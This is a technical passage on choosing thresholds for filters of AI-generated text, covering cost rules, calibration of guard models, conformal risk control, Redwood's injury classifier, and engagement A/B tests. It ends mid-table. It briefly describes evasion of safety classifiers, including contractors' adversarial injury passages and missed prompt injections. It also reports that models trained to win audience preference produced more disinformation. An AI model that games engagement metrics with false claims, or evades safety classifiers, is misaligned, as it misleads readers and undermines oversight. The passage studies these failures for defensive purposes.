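If letting a bad draft through is nine times as bad as blocking a good one, the threshold is 1/10. The filter should then block a draft with an 11% chance of being bad, even though it is probably fine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large credit card payment, although the payment is most likely legitimate.

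The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates it for a system in which an error has a loss of 1: decline when the probability of the best guess is no higher than 1 minus the loss from declining. A filter's guess is always that the draft is good. Compared with sending a good draft, using the fallback loses c and sending a bad draft loses c + d. Dividing both losses by c + d makes the loss from an error 1 and the loss from declining c / (c + d), which gives the same threshold.

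The company has to measure both costs from the same starting point. Elkan found a well-known set of loan data that got this wrong by assigning a cost to refusing a good customer but not to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. For a filter, the natural starting point is the fallback, because readers get it whether the blocked draft was good or bad. Then c is how much better a good draft is than the fallback, and d is how much worse a bad draft is.

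A good fallback makes c small. Say a good subject line is worth 1 point, a bad one −9, and the fallback, a bland template, 0. Then c is 1, d is 9 and the threshold is 10%. If the fallback is the author's own opening words, worth 0.8, c falls to 0.2, d rises to 9.8 and the threshold drops to 2%.

Some faults also do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a general form of the rule, which is to decline when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the loss from declining. Suppose the fallback is the template, a draft with no faults is worth 1 point, clickbait does 3 points of harm and a false claim does 30. A draft with a 10% chance of being clickbait is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, so the filter should release it. If the draft also has a separate 5% chance of being false, its value is 0.85 − 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.95, and the filter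 should block it.

The size of the audience usually doesn't matter to the threshold, because it multiplies both costs equally.

### Two settings for 100,000 drafts

Few companies know c and d precisely, but they can count what a stricter setting costs. Suppose a generator writes 100,000 drafts, of which 5,000 are bad. Setting A catches 80% of the bad drafts and blocks 10% of the good ones. Setting B is stricter, catching 95% of the bad drafts and blocking 30% of the good ones. The last column compares each row with the one above it:

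| Setting | Good drafts blocked | Bad drafts sent | All drafts sent | Extra good drafts blocked per extra bad one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 5,000 | 100,000 | – |
| A | 9,500 | 1,000 | 86,500 | 2.4 |
| B | 28,500 | 250 | 66,750 | 25 |
| Block everything | 95,000 | 0 | 0 | 266 |

Setting A blocks 13,500 drafts and setting B blocks 33,250. Moving from A to B stops 750 more bad drafts but also blocks 19,000 more good ones, or about 25 for each extra bad draft stopped. B is therefore worth choosing only if letting a bad draft through does at least 25 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A company could easily miss this by looking at B alone, which blocks an average of only six good drafts for each bad one, because that average includes the 4,000 bad drafts that A already stops while blocking only about 2.4 good drafts for each.

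The cost rule gives the same answer. Of the 19,750 drafts that B blocks and A sends, 3.8% are bad, which equals c / (c + d) when d is about 25 times c. That rate is lower than the 5% for the generator's output as a whole.

If the fallback is the template, a leak is nine times as bad as a false block, so A is the better setting. If the fallback is the author's opening words, a leak is 49 times as bad, so B is better. The company would then accept blocking an extra fifth of its good drafts, because losing one hardly matters.

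The right setting also depends on how often the generator produces bad drafts. If a better generator cut the share of bad drafts from 5% to 1%, and both settings kept the same error rates, moving from A to B would block 132 more good drafts for each extra bad one stopped. A company that improves its generator should probably relax its filter, even if the old threshold seems safe.

### Checking that 10% means 10%

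The cost rule works only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the drafts to which it gives a probability of 10% really are bad, and likewise for other values. To test this, the company can have people label a random sample of drafts, sort the drafts into bands by predicted probability, and compare each band's average prediction with the share that was actually bad. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 drafts:

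| Predicted probability | Drafts | Average prediction | Actually bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 870 | 1% | 13 (1.5%) |
| 5% to 20% | 100 | 10% | 20 (20%) |
| Above 20% | 30 | 80% | 17 (57%) |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between prediction and reality, weighting each band by its share of the drafts:

ECE = Σ (drafts in band / all drafts) × |average prediction − share actually bad|

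Here it is only about 2%, because most of the drafts are in the easy first band. But a threshold of 10% falls in the second band, where drafts are bad twice as often as predicted. The band around the threshold needs a separate check, with extra labels if it contains few drafts.

Guard models, which classify a chatbot's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, have often done badly on this test. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine of them, using each model's confidence in its own verdict. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and several models were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the replies. One guard model had an ECE of 3.0% on replies from Qwen and 30.1% on replies from Solar, so a company that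 changes its generator should test its scorer again.

Newer models can do better, but an accurate classifier isn't necessarily well calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average calibration error was 8.75%, and two of the most accurate classifiers had less reliable probabilities than the model with that error.

A common repair is temperature scaling. It converts the probability to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and divides by a number T chosen to fit the labelled sample:

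corrected probability = σ(z / T)

With T = 2, a prediction of 98% becomes 87.5% and one of 2% becomes 12.5%. The second draft passed a 10% threshold before the adjustment but would now fail it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), this adjustment cut one guard model's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Temperature scaling can't improve how a scorer ranks drafts. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applied it to detectors of prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack an AI system. One detector had given the attacks it missed an average probability of 1% of being attacks. Scaling raised this to 29%, but the detector still missed all of them at a threshold of 50%.

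Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers a developer's question with a probability and was trained for calibration. Its error was 54%, but 88% of the test examples were attacks, far more than most systems would receive. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found an error of 4.7% over a pool of benchmarks for AI misbehaviour. Within single benchmarks, however, Jev's average prediction typically missed the true share of positive cases by 12.5 percentage points, because that share varied between benchmarks.

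If only the share of bad drafts has changed, Elkan shows how to correct for it. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (new share's odds / old share's odds)

A clickbait scorer trained on equal numbers of good and bad lines will overestimate the probability of clickbait if only 5% of the generator's drafts are clickbait. The odds of clickbait were 1 in the training data and are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, among the drafts. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and multiplying by 0.053 lowers them to 0.47, so the corrected probability is 32%. This correction assumes that good drafts look like the good training examples and bad drafts like the bad ones, so it won't help if the generator has found a new way to write clickbait.

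### Limiting leaks with a labelled sample

A company that can't put a cost on a leak may still be able to name a limit, such as "no more than 1% of drafts should be bad and go out anyway". Conformal risk control turns such a limit into a threshold. The company labels n random drafts, counts how many bad ones each threshold would let through, and picks the loosest threshold for which

(leaks in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

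With 1,000 drafts and a limit of 1%, leaks + 1 can be at most 10.01, so the threshold can allow at most nine leaks. With 99 drafts it cannot allow any, and with fewer than 99 no threshold qualifies.

The extra 1 stands for the next draft, which nobody has labelled. If all 1,001 drafts come from the same source in random order, the next one is no more likely than any other to be a leak. A threshold that lets through at most 10 bad drafts among the 1,001 therefore gives the next draft at most a 10 / 1,001 chance of being a leak, just under 1%. The company doesn't know whether the next draft is bad, so it counts that draft as a leak and allows only nine among the other 1,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Conformal Risk Control* for any loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. They also show that the method isn't wastefully strict, since the true leak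 rate in this example averages at least 0.8% when the scores have no ties.

Unlike the cost rule, the method doesn't need a calibrated score. *CORA* (2026) uses it to limit the harmful actions an AI agent carries out on a phone, and notes that the limit holds however poor the model's raw probabilities are. With a poor scorer, the company has to block more actions.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With 1,000 labelled drafts and nine leaks allowed, the true leak rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%, and it is above 1% nearly half the time. A company that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% should allow only four leaks.

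The leak rate also depends on which drafts are counted. Setting A leaks 1,000 of 100,000 drafts, which is 1% of all drafts, 1.2% of the drafts that readers receive, and 20% of the bad drafts. To limit the share of bad drafts that leak, the company can apply the same formula to a sample of only bad drafts. But when only 5% of drafts are bad, finding 1,000 bad ones requires labelling about 20,000 drafts.

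Readers notice the share of bad texts among those sent, but this share is harder to limit because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the additional drafts it rejects are all good, the bad ones make up more of what is left. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can rise or fall as the threshold tightens, provided that adding or removing one labelled example hardly changes the result.

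Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a quick test of whether such a limit is realistic. If a share μ of drafts is bad and at most a share α of the sent ones may be, the filter has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all drafts. For μ = 5% and α = 1% this is 4.0%, and only a perfect scorer could manage with so little. Setting A withholds 13.5% and still doesn't meet the limit.

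### When the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes that the labelled drafts and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that the drafts themselves give no clue to which came first. New topics, a new generator or a reworded prompt can break this assumption, as can labelling first drafts but sending drafts selected through retries or best-of-N. The labelled sample should therefore come from the same point in the system as the drafts to be filtered. The company also has to finalize the scorer before it chooses the threshold, and the guarantee depends on the labels being accurate.

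Kotte tested language models that answered questions, sorted texts or picked out names. After a move to a different dataset, the results exceeded the error limit in 14 of 16 cases. In all of these, the model's usual error rate was above the limit, so the threshold had to reduce errors to meet it.

A small change in the drafts can matter a lot when the limit on leaks is strict. The standard measure of this change is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old drafts and the new ones. If that distance is 2%, a threshold that limits leaks to 1% on the old drafts guarantees only a 3% limit on the new ones.

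### Limiting false blocks instead

The same method can limit false blocks. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for incoming email, where a false block can cost somebody a real message and there is no fallback. They ranked each new email's score against the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails, and flagged it only if it would be among the most suspicious 1%. They compared this with the usual method of tuning a threshold on a separate validation set. Both methods aimed for false blocks of at most 1%:

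| Scorer | Usual method: false blocks | Usual method: bad email caught | Conformal: false blocks | Conformal: bad email caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on email | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost so much because it gave only 10 different scores to the whole collection (Claude gave 11). Moving the threshold from one score to the next cut false blocks from 1.5% to 0.1%, with no setting in between. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o for each email produced 105 different scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% of bad email. A company that prompts a language model for a probability should count the different answers it gets before planning small adjustments to the threshold.

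Setting a threshold can be even harder for judges that reason in words before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes one that put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When false blocks were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and a fresh set after any change to the model or prompt. When they set BERT's threshold on emails from one collection, the false-block rate on another was 2.1%, above the limit.

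A strict limit on missed attacks can also be achievable but useless. Lan and colleagues gave a slower language model the inputs that their detectors were least certain about. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, they had to give it more than 91% of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked at least 40% of harmless inputs.

### Redwood Research's story filter

An early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how strict a filter can be when wrongly blocking acceptable text does almost no harm. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, had a language model continue short extracts from fan fiction, and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. When the classifier blocked a continuation, the language model wrote another, up to 100 times.

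The researchers looked for the strictest threshold that left the writing about as good as it was without the filter. They didn't assign a penalty to either kind of mistake. Contractors compared pairs of continuations without knowing the classifier's scores, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate the quality at each possible threshold. They chose a threshold of about 0.0018, so the filter blocked any continuation whose estimated chance of describing an injury was above about 0.18%.

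At that threshold, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious texts in a test set of about 100,000. It also blocked 24.5% of the harmless ones. Yet when contractors compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality. Two misses are too few to measure the miss rate exactly, but it was probably below 0.3% on similar text.

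If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.0018 would imply that a leak is about 550 times as bad as a false block. But the researchers had repeated injurious examples in the training data and counted doubtful ones as injurious, so the scores were probably too high to read as probabilities. Another company can use the same method to choose a threshold, but it would need to work out its own number.

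The quality held up because a story can continue in many harmless ways, and the next draft was usually as good as the blocked one. There are far fewer accurate subject lines for a neighbour's post. When most drafts for a post are bad, retrying also sends more bad subject lines, as calculated in the previous section. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for other kinds of writing.

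The low leak rate applied only to ordinary text. The researchers also paid contractors to write passages with injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained it on the results. In one early miss, a character only implied the injury by pointing out that somebody's hand was "your only one". After this training, contractors needed 44 minutes instead of 20 to find another miss, or 26 instead of 13 with a tool that suggested word changes. The training made no clear difference on ordinary text, because the classifier missed only two injuries both before and after it.

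### A test on 970 prompts

A chatbot can't always retry its way out of a false block, because the user's question may be what the filter objects to. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a study from November 2026, used Jev to guard a small chatbot model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They had 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones that sounded dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. One version of the filter blocked any prompt with a harm score of at least 0.5. The other blocked prompts only from 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For the rest, it let the model write a reply and had Jev check that instead:

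| System | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Check on prompts | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Check on prompts and some replies | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Check on prompts, threshold raised to 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

To compare the two systems fairly, the researchers raised the single threshold until it refused as many safe prompts as the two-stage system. The single threshold then let fewer harmful prompts through than the two-stage system did, as the last row shows. After they tuned the two-stage system as well, it answered 3.9% of the harmful prompts, a small gain for a more complex system. Checking replies was not very accurate either, since a researcher judged six of the 13 replies that Jev blocked to be safe.

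The researchers tuned these thresholds on the same prompts they used to score them. In a separate trial, they used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold that refused at most 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining prompts, it refused 14% of the safe ones. That check included only 100 safe prompts, so the difference could be luck, but thresholds tuned on small samples often do worse on new prompts.

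The drop from 73.2% to 2.4% makes the filter look more useful than it would be on a chatbot that already declines most harmful requests, because the small model refused so few by itself. "Answered" also doesn't always mean harmful, since the researcher found six safe answers in a sample of 40 unfiltered answers to harmful prompts.

About three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which makes a strict check look better than it would if fewer were. Moving from the original two-stage system to the strict check on prompts stopped 23 more harmful answers and refused 17 more safe prompts. If only 5% of prompts were harmful, as in the 100,000-draft example, the same error rates would mean about 40 extra refusals for each harmful answer stopped. Real users would probably see fewer extra refusals, since most of their questions are nothing like the test prompts. Anthropic's final classifier,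 for instance, refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

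## What strictness does to user engagement

When a company makes its filter stricter, more readers get the fallback instead of a generated draft. Whether clicks rise or fall depends on how well the newly blocked drafts would have done:

change in clicks = emails affected × (f − e)

Here f is the fallback's click-through rate and e is the rate the newly blocked drafts would have had. Whether those drafts were true doesn't affect the calculation. A stricter filter gains clicks when it blocks drafts that put readers off and loses clicks when it blocks effective clickbait.

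Take the 100,000 drafts from the previous section and suppose each goes to one reader. Good drafts get clicks from 5% of readers. Bad drafts either repel readers (2% click) or tempt them (9%), and the fallback is either strong (4.8%) or weak (4%). All these rates are invented. The lenient filter is setting A, which blocks 13,500 drafts, and the strict one is setting B, which blocks 33,250. The table gives total clicks:

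| Bad drafts | Fallback | No filter | Lenient | Strict | Fallback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repel | Strong | 4,850 | 4,943 | 4,926 | 4,800 |
| Repel | Weak | 4,850 | 4,835 | 4,660 | 4,000 |
| Tempt | Strong | 5,200 | 5,013 | 4,944 | 4,800 |
| Tempt | Weak | 5,200 | 4,905 | 4,678 | 4,000 |

Filtering raises clicks only in the first row. Even there, the strict setting gets slightly fewer clicks than the lenient one, because 19,000 of the 19,750 extra drafts it blocks are good. Nextdoor's emails were probably closest to this row, since readers disliked the generated lines and were used to the fallback. In the last two rows, clicks fall with each step towards strictness.

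The table assumes a defect scorer, which blocks faulty drafts whether or not people would click on them. An engagement scorer blocks drafts with a low e, so a reasonably accurate one raises clicks almost by definition. A rise in clicks is therefore not evidence that such a filter stops clickbait.

### Rejecting dull replies at Chai Research

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an engagement scorer that Chai Research used at runtime in its app for chatting with fictional characters. GPT-J, a small model even then, generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that scored highest.

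The team trained versions of the scorer on different signs of approval. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, and another whether the user would leave the reply alone instead of pressing a button to get a new one. A third predicted both together. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the results compared with no scorer were:

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Users returning on day 30 |
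|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first scorer increased conversation length the most and return visits the least. The second barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many extra users as the first. Each return figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first and second scorers is probably real, but the difference between the second and third may not be. Pressing the button is a small complaint about one reply, but here it predicted whether users would return better than conversation length did.

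The team also trained scorers on star ratings. The scorer that predicted whether a reply would get at least two of four stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and the one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. The scorer that predicted all four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than seeking out the best ones, which is an argument for a lenient filter.

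Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, whereas Nextdoor had gained nothing from extra drafts. But scoring more replies can take time, and the team found that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6.1%. A chatbot's filter can therefore reduce engagement by slowing replies, even if it blocks nothing, though delay hardly matters for an email.

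Chai's results show that removing bad text at runtime can make users more likely to return, at least when a better reply is nearly always available. The results don't cover misleading text, because the characters' replies had no source to contradict and the team didn't measure whether the replies caused harm.

### Faults that earn clicks

Clickbait doesn't always work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, reanalysed 8,977 of Upworthy's headline tests. Upworthy's staff wrote the headlines and readers saw them at random, so no scoring model chose them, at runtime or in training. The researchers rated each headline's concreteness from 0 to 5 by averaging ratings for its words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62, and names of people, places and organisations automatically get 5.

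In the vaguest 8.7% of tests, more concrete headlines got more clicks. In the most concrete 50.9%, they got fewer, and in between, concreteness had no clear effect. At the vague extreme, the researchers' model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one.

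A filter that forces headlines to be specific should gain a few clicks on the vaguest headlines and lose a few on many of the others. The model's coefficients imply that, in a test where the headlines are of average concreteness, a much more concrete headline gets only about 1% fewer clicks. Results also varied so widely that, even in tests with the most concrete headlines, the more concrete one should win roughly 40% of the time.

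Concreteness is only a rough proxy for clickbait. "You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep" gets the top concreteness score because it includes the word "Papillion", although it doesn't reveal that the neighbors want to keep chickens. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias point out that Upworthy's readers may also have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. Responding to a different study of its old headlines, Upworthy said that the media landscape changes so fast that such data quickly becomes obsolete.

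False claims can win an audience too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In the version below, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages against their sources for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks):

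| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Faulty messages before | Faulty messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

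The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. The sales result is much weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods, and the 14% amounts to three or four more deceptive pitches in 1,024. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less false, so greater popularity doesn't have to come with more disinformation.

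Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, but El and Zou checked one case with people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said the trained Llama's pitch would make them more likely to buy.

Here the score was used in training, but part of the result should carry over to a filter. For each pair of messages, the training data kept the one the audience preferred. A best-of-2 filter with an engagement scorer makes the same choice and sends the preferred message to readers. If preferred messages contain more false claims, the emails readers receive will too. The effect should be smaller than in training, because the generator doesn't learn to make more false claims.

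Meta's AdLlama also used its score only in training. Jiang and colleagues report a 6.7% relative gain in average click-through rate, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though given their margin of error the gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers chose which of the model's suggestions to run, so each ad had passed a human check that Nextdoor's subject lines never had. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations with AdLlama, which suggests that they liked its wording. But the analysis centres on clicks, views and the number of ads, so it can't show whether the extra clicks came from clearer ads or more exaggerated ones.

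### Readers who never click

Readers click before they see the content, and are satisfied or dissatisfied afterwards. Complaints and unsubscribes measure annoyance, usually among a small minority. Return visits show whether people still find the service worth opening. A filter can improve one of these measures and worsen another, and some harm doesn't appear in any of them.

Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, paid 149 freelance writers to summarise scientific findings. Some could earn a bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, others if a reader clicked to learn more. The bonus for clicks raised the click rate from 20% to 25%. Among people who saw only the summary, it lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 7 percentage points.

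The writers paid for clicks left out more information, especially about the researchers' methods, but didn't make more false statements. Readers of their summaries were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the research had suggested. A filter that checks only for false claims would have passed most of these summaries, so it needs a separate check for missing information.

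Readers who clicked learned more, and the overall loss of knowledge was small. "This is not a simple story that clickbait is bad," Serra-Garcia said in UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*. But three quarters of the readers didn't click, and a company's click records don't show what those people came to believe. They also don't show what people came to believe after reading an email's subject line without opening the email.

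*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* describes two experiments, with 629 and 1,674 participants. People understood and remembered an article best when its headline was accurate, and correct information in the article was probably not enough to undo the effect of a clickbait headline.

### The first month and the second year

A/B tests can measure how a filter affects engagement, and most companies run them for two weeks or less. That seems long enough for most product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

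Content quality is one of the exceptions. The best evidence comes from three changes at Facebook and YouTube, two of which Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, had already described:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality scores, including one for clickbait, from some users' feeds | After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active than other users |
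| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was above that of a comparison group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, it was higher than without the filter |

In all three cases, stricter treatment of poor content reduced engagement at first and increased it later. Each company would have chosen the laxer option if it had relied on a two-week test.

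This evidence is limited. Facebook's two-year result and YouTube's figures were made public in books, which don't give the size of the later effect. Facebook's test also removed several quality scores at once, although removing those for clickbait and for pages built to show adverts had the largest early effect. Workshop participants thought reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories.

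The delay is probably due to people taking time to change their habits. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to show half of its long-run effect on daily users, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, the share visible after t months is 1 − 2^(−t), or about 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

Unsubscribing is also slow to show up. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) tested a system that considered later effects on the user when deciding whether to send each push notification. The best version sent fewer notifications, users opened a larger share of them, and the number of daily users rose. Raising the limit on notifications without any filtering also slightly increased daily users, but seemed to reduce the number of people the service could still reach. So few people became unreachable during the test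 that this drop could have been chance.

These long-run tests changed which posts or videos people saw, or whether they got a notification, but none filtered the wording of generated text. When something was held back, people got another post or nothing. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern when a company blocks clickbait subject lines, but if it replaces them with a dull template, readers may lose interest in that instead.

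### Refusals that users can see

Unlike the reader in Papillion, a chatbot's user often knows that a filter blocked a draft, because the reply is a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in all. Participants played someone with a harmless reason for asking in half the exchanges and a malicious reason in the other half. The replies were of five kinds: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, or "partial compliance", which is a vague answer about the general topic that omits the usable details with no notice that they are missing.

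People liked every kind of refusal less than a full answer. Flat refusals did worst. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much, and refusals that gave reasons and offered related information fell in between. Ratings depended far more on whether the reply matched what people expected than on the motive they had been assigned. People preferred full answers even when the request was malicious, so satisfaction alone is a poor guide to how strict a safety filter should be.

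The study provides little evidence about return visits. Participants rated how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but they were US volunteers who were role-playing, and each saw single replies prepared in advance.

Partial compliance is also a questionable choice for a filter meant to prevent misleading text, because it works by hiding that anything is missing. A refusal with reasons loses some goodwill, but users learn that they need to look elsewhere. A company should write the refusal message itself rather than let a general reward model pick it. Zheng and colleagues tested six scorers, including GPT-4o as a judge. The scorers often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, while several gave flat refusals the top scores when the request was malicious.

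Silent fallbacks avoid irritating users with refusals, but they also remove a source of feedback. Chatbot users can object to an unreasonable refusal or rephrase the question, but email recipients don't know when a filter has blocked a good subject line. A company that uses silent fallbacks therefore has to review a sample of blocked drafts to find the ones its filter should have allowed.

### An A/B test of strictness

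A company can measure the trade-off for its own readers with four groups: no filter, a lenient filter, a strict filter and the fallback only. The fourth group shows whether the generator is worth having. The company should randomize by user rather than by email, because unsubscribing and return visits depend on all the emails a person has received. All groups should get emails about the same posts at the same times. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* warns that companies often credit the text with gains that came from better timing or targeting.

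The unfiltered group receives the bad drafts, so it should be small. It should not receive drafts on topics such as health and crime, or any draft that the source check rates as almost certainly false. Knowingly sending false drafts in a commercial email could be illegal, and complaints from this group count towards the spam rate for all of the company's mail.

The system should generate and score a draft for every email in every group, even where it sends something else. The company can then compare groups on just those emails where their filters disagree, which needs much less data. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, the lenient filter raises the click-through rate from 4.85% to 4.943%. The usual formula for the number of emails needed in each group is

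n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Here n is about 845,000. But 86.5% of those emails are identical in the two groups. Among the 13.5% that differ, the rates are 4.11% for the blocked drafts and 4.8% for the fallback, and n drops to about 14,000. Collecting 14,000 such emails takes about 104,000 emails in each group, an eighth as many. Both figures are minimums, because emails to the same person aren't independent.

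Spam complaints are rarer, but detecting a large difference in their rate takes somewhat fewer emails. Telling a complaint rate of 0.10% from one of 0.15% takes about 78,000 emails in each group.

To measure falsehoods, people should check a random sample of the lines sent in each group against their sources, without knowing which group a line came from or how many clicks it got. If every bad draft is treated as false, the error rates used earlier would put about 100 false lines in a sample of 2,000 with no filter, 20 with the lenient filter and five with the strict one. With 500 lines per group, the counts for the lenient and strict filters would be about five and one, too close to tell apart. The sample should include fallbacks, which can also mislead readers.

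Return visits should be the main measure of engagement. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that the short-run version of a long-run goal is often hard to beat as a predictor, so a company that wants people to keep coming back should count visits instead of using a complicated index of clicks. If half of users visit in a typical week, detecting a fall to 49.75% requires about 630,000 people in each group. Smaller companies will have to accept more uncertainty.

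Twelve weeks is a sensible length, given the one-month half-life on social media, and it gives readers time to tire of a repeated template. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* puts the usual decline in clicks on templates at 15% to 25% over 30 days, but cites no source.

The company should write down the end date and the decision rule before the test starts. The rule might be to adopt the strict filter if it at least halves the rate of false lines and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.5% in weekly visitors. The company should not end the test early, even if clicks look good, because clickbait is good at getting early clicks. Checking ten times and stopping at the first "significant" difference also raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

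The company can, however, stop early for harm. It can check complaints and unsubscribes once a week and end a group's treatment if either is clearly worse than with the fallback alone. If each measure is tested at a 0.2% false-alarm rate in each of 12 weekly checks, the total chance of stopping a group by mistake stays below 5%. The test should also end if the spam rate reaches 0.3%, Gmail's upper limit, even if the weekly comparisons show no clear harm.

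After choosing a setting, the company should keep a small group of users on the lenient filter for another year or two. After one month, Facebook's users were more active without the clickbait score. That effect later reversed, but a twelve-week test might have missed the change.

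## How selecting by score can favour the wrong text

Clickbait can raise clicks, so a filter that selects for clicks may keep the clickbait it was meant to remove. This can happen even when no spammer or attacker is involved.

### A perfect click scorer would still send clickbait

An engagement scorer blocks clickbait only where clickbait loses clicks. Where clickbait wins clicks, the same scorer selects it. Suppose a generator writes two drafts for every post, one plain and one clickbait. The clickbait draft would get more clicks on a share w of the posts, and the scorer picks the draft with more clicks with probability q. The share of posts that go out with clickbait is then

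wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)

The first part counts the posts where clickbait wins and the scorer is right, and the second counts those where clickbait loses and the scorer is wrong. The middle rows of the table use accuracies close to those of Nextdoor's scorer and Jung and An's best ones. The values of w are invented:

| Scorer's accuracy | Clickbait sent if it would win on 40% of posts | Clickbait sent if it would win on 60% of posts |
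|---|---|---|
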